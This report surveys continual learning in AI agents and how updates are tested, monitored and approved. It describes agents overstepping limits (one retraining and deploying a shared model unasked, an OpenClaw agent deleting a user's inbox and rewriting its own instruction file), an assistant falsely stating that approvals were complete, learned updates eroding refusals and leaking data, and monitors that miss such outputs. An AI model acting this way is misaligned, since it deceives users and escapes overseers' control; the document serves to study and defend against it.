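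The paper's method, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries and never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns the lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes duplicates, so no single step can erase the rest of the list.

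ACE raised the agent's average score on the app tasks from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without the correct answers, the agent still scored 57.2%, because it could see whether its code had worked. Financial documents provide no such signal. On a test of tagging items in company filings, an agent that learned as it worked improved from 70.7% to 76.7% when it received the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. On a second financial test, which involved calculations, it improved either way. Asking people is therefore most useful when an agent gets no clear signal from its work, since that is when trusting its own conclusions is riskiest.

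### Changing the weights

Notes and instructions take up room in the model's context, the text it can consider at once, and the agent has to find the right ones for each task. Knowledge in the model's weights has neither problem, but a model trained on a fact may not learn it.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model short passages to learn, then questioned it without showing it the passages. Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own study material:

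1. The model reads a passage and lists several things that follow from it.
2. The system trains a copy of the model on this list, using LoRA, the method that trains a small add-on to the weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The system compares several such lists and trains the model to write more like the one that produced the best answers.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
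|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. An invoice agent trained on the sentence "this supplier uses code 12" might likewise fail to use the code when an invoice arrived from that supplier. It would probably learn more from restatements of the sentence and from its consequences, such as which invoices the code applies to.

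SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test each list, and its training needs questions with known answers for every passage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures how much each update would make the model forget, then rejects or scales down the update if that amount is too large.

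Another way to reduce forgetting is to change what the model imitates. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce an expert's answer word for word, even if it would have reached the same result another way. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher. They use two copies of the model and give only one of them an expert's demonstration. The other copy attempts the task, and training moves its choices toward those the first copy would have made at the same points. Because the model trains on its own attempts, it changes less than it would by copying unfamiliar text. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this taught new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning, with much less forgetting, and that one model could learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

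*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) further supports learning from the model's own attempts. It found that a related method preserved old abilities better than fine-tuning on answers the teacher copy had written.

 

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why self-distillation can preserve old answers better than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of an old, correct line of reasoning toward zero if it conflicts with the new task, and preserves it otherwise. Under the theory's assumptions, self-distillation lets the model keep producing the old reasoning. However, *iSDFT* (2026) cites later experiments in which forgetting increased under self-distillation, so builders still have to retest old abilities after each update.

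### Which kind of update to choose

The options differ in how an agent can lose what it has learned, how easily people can undo a lesson, and whether people can read it.

| Where the lesson is | How the agent can lose or misuse it | How to undo it | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Fails to retrieve it, or applies it to the wrong task | Delete the note | Yes |
| Saved skill | Reuses code whose assumptions no longer hold | Delete the code or restore an older version | Yes, if they can read code |
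| Instructions, rewritten whole | Erases details in a later rewrite | Restore an older version, losing later lessons | Yes |
| Instructions, separate entries | Follows a wrong or outdated entry | Delete the entry | Yes, though a long list takes time |
| Class mean in PLDA | Shifts the mean with wrong labels | Subtract the picture's features, if stored | Only the class name and any stored pictures |
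| Weights | Overwrites it in later training | Restore older weights, losing later lessons | No |

A LoRA add-on is a partial exception to the last row. If the operators keep it separate from the main weights, they can remove it without retraining the model, but doing so removes every lesson it holds.

Deleting a note may not remove its effects either. If the invoice agent wrote a script based on a wrong tax code, the script will keep using that code after the agent deletes the note. So the agent needs to record which skills and instructions it derived from each answer.

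A fact such as a tax code naturally belongs in a separate entry, where a colleague can read, correct or delete it and the change takes effect at once. Changing the weights makes more sense for abilities that are hard to put into words, or that the agent needs so often that retrieving them would be wasteful. Even then, if the operators keep the original examples as text, they can remove the bad ones and retrain.

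### How much current agents gain from experience

An agent that scores well on its fiftieth task may simply be a good agent. To measure what it has learned, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time. The normalised gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

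In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. If it leaves 40% of its query budget unused without experience and 55% with experience, its gain is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 25%. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard what it learned that is now out of date.

The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory, just the full history of its earlier work in its context. The table compares five systems that all used GPT-5.4.

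| System | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex, a coding agent that compresses its history | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on gain, and the margins of error are wide (about nine points either way for the full history). ACE did poorly here despite its large improvement on the app tasks. One likely reason is that those tasks kept using the same apps, while these environments change partway through. ACE gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so most of its benefit came from meeting the same conditions repeatedly.

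Keeping the full history doesn't always work. When Froger and colleagues let agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarising it, success on programming tasks was lower than in fresh sessions by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Asawa and colleagues designed their problems so that earlier ones would help with later ones, whereas Froger and colleagues used ordinary tasks, where much of the history was a distraction.

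The choice of tasks also affects which memory systems look good. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared task sequences built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later with sequences that had no such guarantee. The memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge on the first kind, but barely differed on the second, where memory often produced only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A company whose agent handles unrelated requests should therefore expect less from memory than benchmarks with closely linked tasks suggest.

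*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tests newer models on longer professional assignments. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check security and write notices for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels. With feedback on failed work and one chance to revise it, the system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

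These scores measure the ability to do linked work, and only part of that is learning. An agent can fail a level because it forgot something or because the level was too hard. Telling these causes apart would require a second run with the agent's memory reset before each task, which the researchers describe but report no results for. The harness also affects the scores. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the levels in one harness and 16.8% in another, though harnesses differ in much more than memory.

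Neither benchmark tested agents that change their own weights. The evidence on weight updates comes mostly from single models learning passages or skills in controlled experiments, so it can't yet show whether an agent in a workplace would do better by training on its colleagues' answers or by writing them down.

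## Testing what an update has done to behaviour

A lesson can change how an agent behaves in situations it wasn't meant for, whether the agent writes the lesson down or trains on it. Suppose the invoice agent passes a safety test in January by refusing to give a supplier's bank details to anyone outside the accounts team. In March, a colleague in accounts complains that its payment summaries lack account numbers, so the agent writes itself an instruction to include them in every summary. In April, the warehouse asks for a summary to forward to a haulage firm, and the agent sends one that includes the account numbers.

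The January test could not have caught this because it examined the agent before the new instruction existed, (θ₀, M₀) in the earlier notation, while the warehouse dealt with (θ₀, M₁). A test of the new skill in March would also have passed, since the summaries for accounts now contain what accounts wanted. To find the problem, somebody had to ask the changed agent for a summary on an outsider's behalf.

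*Endogenous misalignment* is unsafe behaviour that an agent's own updates produce during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, define it by comparing the agent before learning, A₀, with the agent after K updates, A_K. It has occurred if

J(A_K; Q) < J(A₀; Q)

where Q is a set of tasks, each with a safety rule, and J is the share of them that the agent handles without breaking the rule. The result depends on Q. If Q contains only summaries for accounts, the two sides are equal and the problem doesn't show.

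### Four ways to learn unsafe behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that learn by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps that produce and combine answers). For three of these four kinds of learning, they used the same safety test of 160 requests to write malicious code. The table shows how often the agent refused and what it gained from the same kind of learning.

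| What changed | Gain in skill | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on problems it set itself | Mathematics test, 54.0% to 72.6% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory: a coding agent that stores strategies from past attempts | Software problems, 46% to 60% | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: a system that rearranges its own steps to score better | Programming test, 81.6% to 93.3% | 36.3% | 5.6% |

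Each row uses a different model, so the figures can't be used to rank the routes. When Shao and colleagues tested memory and workflow changes on the same model, its refusal rate fell by 34 and 31 percentage points respectively.

Checking the lessons for harmful content would have given little warning. The first model's self-made problems were ordinary programming exercises, but its rate of safe responses on a separate test of 400 harmful requests still fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Training the original model to imitate its correct solutions instead lowered the rate to 52.25%. The improved workflow, which drafted three answers and picked one, also looked harmless. But it was more likely to pick detailed answers, and more detailed malicious code does more damage.

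Training also made an agent that operates desktop software less cautious. It had refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but carried out the request after practising on tasks it had generated. The share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and on phishing websites the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

Weight changes caused the damage gradually, but memory could cause it suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Monthly testing could leave such behaviour undetected for weeks.

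In a related experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models a written history of past cases and ratings, then a new request. With the history, the models acted against the interests of the customer or the company 71.8% of the time on average. One model answered a question about the exchange policy by issuing a refund. Without the history, no model did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the result shows how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often real records are misleading.

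In a test of tool reuse, agents were given 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second required using that tool where carelessness is dangerous, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The main results include no figure for agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it is unclear how much of this risk comes from reuse. Agents were also bad at vetting other people's tools. When six models were offered 371 software projects with hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused 7.3% of them.

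### How much the remedies helped

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. For weights, they trained the model further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For memory, they prompted the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they prompted the picking step to avoid unsafe answers.

| Route | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
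|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the three remedies restored safe answers to their original level. The remedy for weights recovered about 70% of the loss, but that was only 13 more safe answers out of 400. The other two recovered roughly a quarter. The memory instruction did not reduce the agent's skill, since the agent still solved 60% of its software problems.

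A warning helped most with outside tools. When the researchers told the agent to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, the best model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. Every project in the test was malicious, so the result doesn't show how many safe ones a warned agent would refuse. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest scanning the code before saving it and checking it again before each reuse, but did not test this.

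Storing examples of refusals is another possible remedy. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents that remembered only refusals were the hardest to misuse but completed fewer harmless tasks. A safety test therefore needs to include some requests that the agent should carry out.

### SEABench

Shao and colleagues mostly compared an agent's overall safety before and after learning. Das and colleagues built SEABench to trace individual failures to what the agent had learned. Their agent is a personal assistant for a fictional woman, Alice, with access to 2,220 records of her email, health, finances, travel and other affairs. Its weights never change, but in each test sequence it can change one part of its harness (standing instructions, memory or tools).

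The benchmark has 48 sequences, one for every combination of three kinds of update, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, carrying rules or information into the wrong setting, stating guesses as facts, and weakening requirements such as approval. Each sequence has five learning tasks and five safety tests, for a total of 480 tasks. On the learning tasks, the agent can try up to three times and gets feedback on how well it completed the work, but not on its safety. Feedback is similar in many workplaces, because colleagues notice a missing account number sooner than an unnecessary one.

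Das and colleagues then switched learning off and gave the safety tests to both the agent that had learned and a copy that never had. They did this with three models, for a total of 720 tests.

| | Unlearned agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Safety failure traced to learning | 0% | 43.9% |

The 0% results from how the researchers selected the cases. They started each sequence with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the unlearned agent completed safely. An automatic search then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version on which the learned agent failed and the unlearned one stayed safe. Because the search was designed to find failures, the 43.9% is also much higher than an ordinary user should expect.

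A fairer comparison counts every candidate test that the search tried, including those it discarded. Each agent attempted 3,435 of them. The learned agent failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unlearned one 833 times (24%). From the published totals, the pairs divide like this:

| | Unlearned agent safe | Unlearned agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent safe | 2,088 | 242 |
| Learned agent failed | 514 | 591 |

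Learning clearly made failures more common on these tasks. The difference in ordinary work could be smaller, because the search favoured tests that only the learned agent would fail. A single comparison can also mislead, since in 242 cases only the unlearned agent failed. Agents vary from run to run, so one failure by the learned agent and one safe run by its copy don't prove that learning caused the failure.

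### What the agents had learned

| Kind of update | Share of tests with a failure | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 55.8% | Code written for one task exposes data in another |
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | A rule containing "always" overrides an earlier safety rule |
| Memory | 37.1% | The agent stores a fact or rule without the situation it applied to |

This ranking depends on the model. Memory produced both the lowest failure rate of any combination, 18.8% with Grok 4.3, and the highest, 70.0% with Kimi K2.5. Across all kinds of update, Kimi K2.5 failed in 61% of tests, Grok 4.3 in 41% and GPT 5.6 Luna in 30%. A builder can't assume that one kind of update is safe for a particular model because it was safest on average.

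In one sequence, an agent running GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a tool that assembles the details of a hiking trip. The tool hid booking references only if the agent switched that option on. When Alice later wanted to reply to her hiking club, the agent's answer included one version with the references visible and another with them hidden. An agent running Kimi K2.5 made a worse mistake after changing its instructions so that "approval needed" meant assuming the standard approval limits. When Alice asked it to tell a vendor coordinator that a record was still pending, it wrote that the internal approvals were complete and that Finance and Legal had cleared their queues.

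Some of the rewritten tests ask for the disclosure directly. In one, Alice wants to tell a friend she may be late for dinner, and asks the agent to include her insurance numbers and "the specific banking details". The learned agent included them and the unlearned one didn't. Some people would say the learned agent was simply following instructions, so the failure rate depends partly on how much an assistant should protect users from their own requests.

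A language model judged all the tests. People also made 70 of the judgments, and on those the model caught every safety failure and wrongly flagged two safe responses. This suggests that judging errors explain little of the result.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch harmful outputs by reading the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. One model labels each risky item in the reasoning, such as an unsupported claim, and tracks whether the agent drops it or includes it in its plan. A trained classifier picks out suspicious patterns, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still in the final plan.

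On 192 examples held out of training, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning may show only that it will use the tool, so a monitor for tools has to read the output as well.

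False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than they seem from these figures. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would catch about seven of them and also flag about 96 safe ones. The method also needs the model's full reasoning. Grok 4.3's reasoning is encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna provides only summaries, in which the difference between learned and unlearned agents was much weaker.

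### A procedure for testing updates

A monitor works on outputs one at a time, after the agent has already learned the behaviour. To catch a bad update earlier, a builder can adapt the paired design of SEABench:

1. Save a copy of the agent before it learns anything, and another after every update.
2. Prepare tests of the new skill, of old tasks the agent already does properly, and of situations that resemble the lesson but where it should not apply.
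3. Switch learning off, so that the tests don't change the agent, and run the learned and unlearned versions on the same tests several times.
4. If the learned version does worse, remove updates until the failure disappears.
5. Go back to the last good version, and remove anything the agent derived from the bad update.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for using all three kinds of test. Its system applies each proposed lesson temporarily and compares the result with the unchanged agent, by default on eight tests of the new skill, 16 of look-alike situations and 16 of old tasks. It then accepts the lesson, narrows the conditions for using it, or rejects it. In one run it accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved the new skill enough to be accepted on that test alone, because they went wrong in 23%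 of look-alike situations on average.

The two other sets of tests catch different problems. When Tang and colleagues removed the look-alike tests, the share of accepted updates that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. When they removed the old tasks, the average damage to those tasks rose from 1.3% to 5.2%.

The tests should not change to suit the update. In *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a model uses records of earlier runs to write eight tests for each of an agent's skills. Some check the answer, others the steps, and others whether past mistakes recur. If an edit to a skill fails its tests, the agent can try to repair it up to three times before the system restores the old version. Of the repaired skills, 9% turned out to have damaged old abilities when the tests stayed fixed during repair, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests after seeing each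 edit. The difference arose because the new tests could be easier, so a bad edit could pass.

It is important to test the steps an agent takes, because it can skip a precaution and still answer correctly. Yi and colleagues describe a search skill that removed duplicate passages before ranking the rest. An edit added a better ranking method but dropped the removal step. The answers were still right on searches without duplicates, and only a test for the missing step exposed the error.

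These tests protect skills, and Yi and colleagues did not measure whether they prevent unsafe behaviour. But a builder can write a safety rule as the same kind of test. For the invoice agent, one test could check that no summary for an outsider contains an account number.

### Comparing with the unlearned copy

The builder should rerun the unlearned copy each time instead of reusing its old results, because companies that host language models change them without announcing a new version (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*). If the invoice agent fails a test in April that it passed in January, a change by the provider may be the cause. If the unlearned copy now fails too, the agent's own lessons probably didn't cause the failure.

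In SEABench's full set of candidates, the two agents gave different safety results on 22% of tests, and the learned agent was the one that failed in 68% of those. At these rates, the comparison needs about 260 independent paired tests for an 80% chance of showing that the difference isn't luck, and more if failures are rarer.

### Finding the update responsible

SEABench attributes failures to the learning process as a whole. Das and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a failure to a particular update would require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that update.

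*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a test of how one learned technique affected an agent's behaviour. Agents in a simulated world had learned over 30 hours to make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough, and had recorded the technique in their memory files. The researchers erased every mention of it from one agent's files. That agent then built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

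Removing updates one at a time to find the cause of a failure is slow, but saved versions allow a faster search. If the agent has made 50 updates and one of them caused the failure, the builder can test the version from halfway through, see which half contains the cause, and repeat, which takes about six rounds. The result can be misleading if two updates cause the failure together. For example, one note might classify a haulage firm as a partner while another allows partners to see account numbers, and deleting either would stop the leak.

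*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that deleting a skill, even cleanly, also shortens the text the model reads, which may separately affect its behaviour. The test result holds only for the configuration the builder tested. With a different model, the same update may be harmless or do more damage.

### Rolling back

Few systems can undo what they have learned. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between rolling back the agent's stored state, a half-finished task, and effects on the outside world, such as a payment. Restoring a saved version rolls back only the stored state.

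Deleting a faulty entry is often not enough, as with the wrong tax code that survived in a script. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record did not change how often the agent revealed its contents, because they survived in the agent's summaries, plans and cached text. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tested a method that traces what an agent derived from a bad memory, keeps whatever has other support and redoes the rest. The method recovered from 85.3% of faults. Deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved worked in 34.0% of cases. Wiping the whole memory worked in only 40.7%, because it also destroyed every good lesson. Even with the tracing method, the fault returned in 26.6% of cases, so the builder has to rerun the failed test after a rollback.

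The choice of which version to restore should depend on safety results as well as task performance. *MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent that saves its skills after every round of learning and goes back to the best-performing set if a new one does worse. This protects against lost skill but not against endogenous misalignment. In SEABench, learning improved task completion in eight of the nine combinations of model and update type, so a rule based only on completion would have kept most of the unsafe agents. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that whatever proposes an update should not be the only judge of that update.

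### What testing costs and what it misses

By default, Tang and colleagues' system runs 40 tests on each of the two versions, so each proposed lesson takes 80 runs, and the system can propose three lessons after one task. Yi and colleagues' method is cheaper because it tests only the skills that an update touches. It adds about 14% to the cost of running the agent. On one benchmark, it cut the loss on old tasks from 18.7 percentage points to 7.3, while the score on new tasks fell by 1.5 points. A builder can also test a day's updates together and look for the cause only if something fails.

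Good tests can help people review updates faster and more accurately. Yi and colleagues asked 18 software-engineering students to judge whether edits to skills were safe to accept. When they saw only the changed text, the students were right 54.8% of the time and took a median of 95 seconds. When they also saw the tests, they were right 84.6% of the time and took 61 seconds.

In an audit of 600 edits, the same tests still missed 11% of the harmful ones and blocked 8% of the good ones. They were weakest at protecting old tasks that resembled none of the tests. Such a task got worse after 18% of accepted updates, compared with 4% for a task that resembled a test. A small set of tests can also miss a problem it was designed to find. For example, an update that goes wrong in one out of ten look-alike situations has about a 19% chance of passing 16 tests of such situations.

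Updates that are safe on their own can fail when combined. When Yi and colleagues changed five connected skills at once, the share of problems their tests caught fell from 71% to 52%. SEABench doesn't cover this danger, because each of its agents could change only one part of its harness.

Some contexts don't exist when the builder runs the tests. The people testing the invoice agent in March may not have known that the warehouse would start forwarding summaries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking an update when the agent makes it and again whenever the agent reuses it. For the invoice agent, that could be a simple check of who will receive each summary before it leaves the company.

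This last check is especially important because tests work worst on irreversible actions. Yi and colleagues' method tests a skill by running it and then resetting the surroundings, so its F-score was 0.90 on ordinary edits but 0.61 where irreversible actions were involved. Restoring an old version of the invoice agent would stop it from sending more account numbers, but the haulage firm would still have the ones it received in April.

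## Deciding which learning steps need human approval

People can test an agent's update only if they know about it. In September 2026, the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced a model although nobody had mentioned training.

The researchers used one open-weights model, which a company can download and run itself, in two roles. It powered the coding agent, and it also powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had made up. For example, a request for a new column showing the rating minus 1.09 should have produced

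`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

At first the application scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the system. The agent had access to the application's code and the model's weights, along with tools for testing, training and deployment. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it and deployed the result. The new model then powered the application and all future copies of the agent.

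Agents were more likely to propose training when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even without any hint of it in the task or code, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The training also changed behaviour unrelated to kelp. In Irregular's tests, retraining enabled a model to repeat sensitive information without access to the source, and removed a refusal that a model had previously learned. Such changes affect every service and agent that runs on the shared model.

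The researchers created these conditions by choosing a language the model couldn't know, supplying everything needed to retrain it, and using one model in both roles. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary repair request can lead to retraining, but not how often this would happen in a real company. Training is also a reasonable way to teach a model a new language, and a human engineer might have done the same. Irregular is concerned that training and deployment can each be legitimate while nobody has authorised the lasting change they produce together.

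### Five decisions and four kinds of permission

A builder can avoid this by authorising the steps separately. The agent's learning involves at least five decisions: what to learn, whom to ask, what to store, whether to change the weights, and whether to release the result. For each one, the builder can choose among four kinds of permission.

| Permission | Delay | Human work | What happens to a bad choice |
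|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | None | None in advance | It takes effect at once, and somebody has to discover it |
| Choice within a preset list | None for anything on the list | Writing the list and keeping it current | The list limits the damage |
| Notice with a veto | The length of the veto period | Reading the notices | It takes effect unless somebody objects in time |
| Prior approval | Until somebody answers | One decision per request | It takes effect only if the reviewer misses the problem |

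The best permission depends on how often the agent makes the decision and how easily people can undo it.

**What to learn.** Letting the agent choose its own learning tasks is fairly safe, because choosing a task changes nothing by itself and people can stop the task at any time. A bad choice mostly wastes effort. If the agent has to wait for approval, it can miss the chance to learn. For example, David might have left the lobby before a manager agreed that the hotel robot could learn his face. A preset list of allowed tasks avoids the wait but limits the robot to learning the kinds of things its designers foresaw. A daily notice of planned tasks takes a few minutes to read and works for anything that can wait overnight.

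**Whom to ask.** The agent can't take back a question once a colleague has read it, and the question may contain a customer's details. Letting the agent choose freely adds no delay, but it can then pick whichever teacher sets the easiest standard, which makes its learning riggable, meaning that the agent can influence what it is taught. A veto period and prior approval both delay every question. Approving a question can also take nearly as long as answering it, so prior approval makes sense mainly for questions that leave the company. A preset list with one named person for each subject adds no delay and needs changing only when staff change jobs.

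**What to store.** Operators can easily delete a stored entry if the agent has recorded what it derived from that entry. But there are many entries, so approving each one is a lot of work. Free choice lets the agent use a lesson at once, but any error remains until somebody finds it. A list can allow some kinds of entry, such as a supplier's tax code, and exclude others, such as rules about who may see bank details. Notice with a veto suits single facts. Prior approval suits standing instructions and scripts, because each affects many tasks and both caused safety failures in SEABench, a benchmark that compared assistants that had learned with assistants that had not.

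Requiring approval before an agent trains a private copy of its weights would delay every experiment and prevent little harm, provided that a preset list limits the data it can train on. Training the copy affects no users, and the operators can delete it. Without the list, the copy could learn sensitive information. Giving notice of a training run is useful mainly when the run is expensive enough that somebody might want to stop it.

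*Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent with this kind of freedom. Engineers state goals and constraints for a large recommendation system, and the agent looks for changes to the system's weights that would meet them. It has tested more than 2,000 sets of edits in a restricted environment. The engineers choose which successful sets to test live and decide what to ship.

Releasing a newly trained model affects everyone who uses it. Operators can restore the old weights, but they can't undo what the new model did before then. Releases are also rare compared with stored entries, so approving each one beforehand takes little work. Operators could use a preset list to allow automatic release of updates that pass fixed tests, which is faster but relies entirely on those tests. Giving people notice and a chance to veto a release also relies entirely on the tests if nobody reads the notice.

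The robot in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) is free to choose both how to change its weights and whether to release the changed version. It works during what the researchers call the day. At night it can run practice tasks with and without an edit to its weights. It then keeps an edit or changes nothing, and starts the next day's work with the resulting weights. No stronger model advises it, and the only outside signal is whether it completed each task. The robot can therefore improve without waiting for anyone, but a completed task doesn't show that it acted safely.

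### Permissions for the invoice agent

The table applies the scheme to the agent that processes invoices. The monthly workloads are invented and exclude the time colleagues spend answering questions.

| Decision | Permission | Monthly review work | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to learn | Preset list: tax codes, payment terms, invoice layouts | 10 minutes to update the list | Stop the task |
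| Whom to ask | Preset list: one named person per subject | 10 minutes to update the list | Correct the list, though the question stays sent |
| Which facts to store | Notice, with a veto until the next payment run | 80 entries at 1 minute each | Delete the entry and whatever the agent derived from it |
| Which instructions and scripts to store | Prior approval, with test results | 10 changes at 5 minutes each | Restore the old version |
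| Whether to change the weights | Free choice on a private copy, using only reviewed entries | None | Delete the copy |
| Whether to release | Prior approval | One release at 2 hours | Restore the old model, though its payments stay made |

This adds up to four and a half hours a month. If the company instead required prior approval for everything, including 100 learning tasks and 100 questions at a minute each and 20 training runs at ten minutes each, the total would be nearly 11 hours. The delay might matter more than the time spent reviewing. The agent would need three approvals to learn one tax code (for the task, the question and the entry), so if each took two hours on average, it would learn the code six hours later.

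Under these permissions, the agent would have needed approval in March for its instruction to put account numbers in every payment summary. A reviewer in accounts might still have approved it, because it was exactly the change that accounts had asked for. The approval request therefore needs to include the results of tests in which an outsider asks for a summary.

### Permissions the agent can't change

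An agent can lose a rule that exists only in its instructions. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to a user's email. The user had told it to confirm before acting. When its working memory filled up, the agent compressed its history, lost that instruction and began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

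In another cited case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that defines its behaviour. People noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later. Some add-on skills for OpenClaw authorise the agent to change its own settings, instructions and memory without asking the user.

The company therefore has to enforce permissions through the agent's access rights. It could let the invoice agent's account save a candidate model but let only the reviewer's account put that model into service. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the preset lists or the record of approvals.

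An agent that can write to a model's weights can change them even without training tools, by editing the numbers directly, as the agent in *Weight Coding* does. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tests language models on editing themselves and repairing a damaged copy of themselves. The most important access right is the right to replace the model that people are using.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

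Prior approval and vetoes both depend on someone having time to read the proposed updates. The students in Yi and colleagues' study took about a minute to judge an edit when they could see test results, so at that rate an hour of review a day would cover about 60 updates. If an agent proposed 100 a day, five of them harmful, about 40 would go unread, and these could include some of the harmful ones.

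| | Prior approval | Notice with a one-day veto |
|---|---|---|
| Updates waiting after ten days | 400 | None beyond the veto period |
| Unread updates that take effect each day | None | 40 |
| Harmful updates among them | None | 2 on average |

An overloaded approval system becomes slow, and after ten days a new update would wait almost seven days for review. An overloaded veto system stays fast but lets the agent decide for itself on any update nobody reads, while its records may still suggest that people are in control. Prior approval would have the same flaw if reviewers started approving updates without reading them, as they may when facing a backlog of 400.

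Real systems can produce far more than 100 updates a day. Vigil, ByteDance's support agent, stored about 800 pieces of knowledge a day. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw's public collection of skills passed 5,400 within 60 days of launch, or about 90 a day, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

Reviewers who read quickly can still make mistakes. Even with test results, the students were wrong about 15% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who read 60 updates a day would misjudge about nine of them.

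An agent can reduce the load by discarding weak proposals before a person sees them. The agent in *Weight Coding* first measures each edit on one day's data. It then measures the edits with large effects again on other days and drops any that helped on one day and hurt on another, so engineers don't have to look at most of the 2,000 edits. This works because a recommendation system produces numbers that show whether an edit helped. The invoice agent has no similar measure of whether a new instruction will expose somebody's bank details, so its filter would need safety tests as well.

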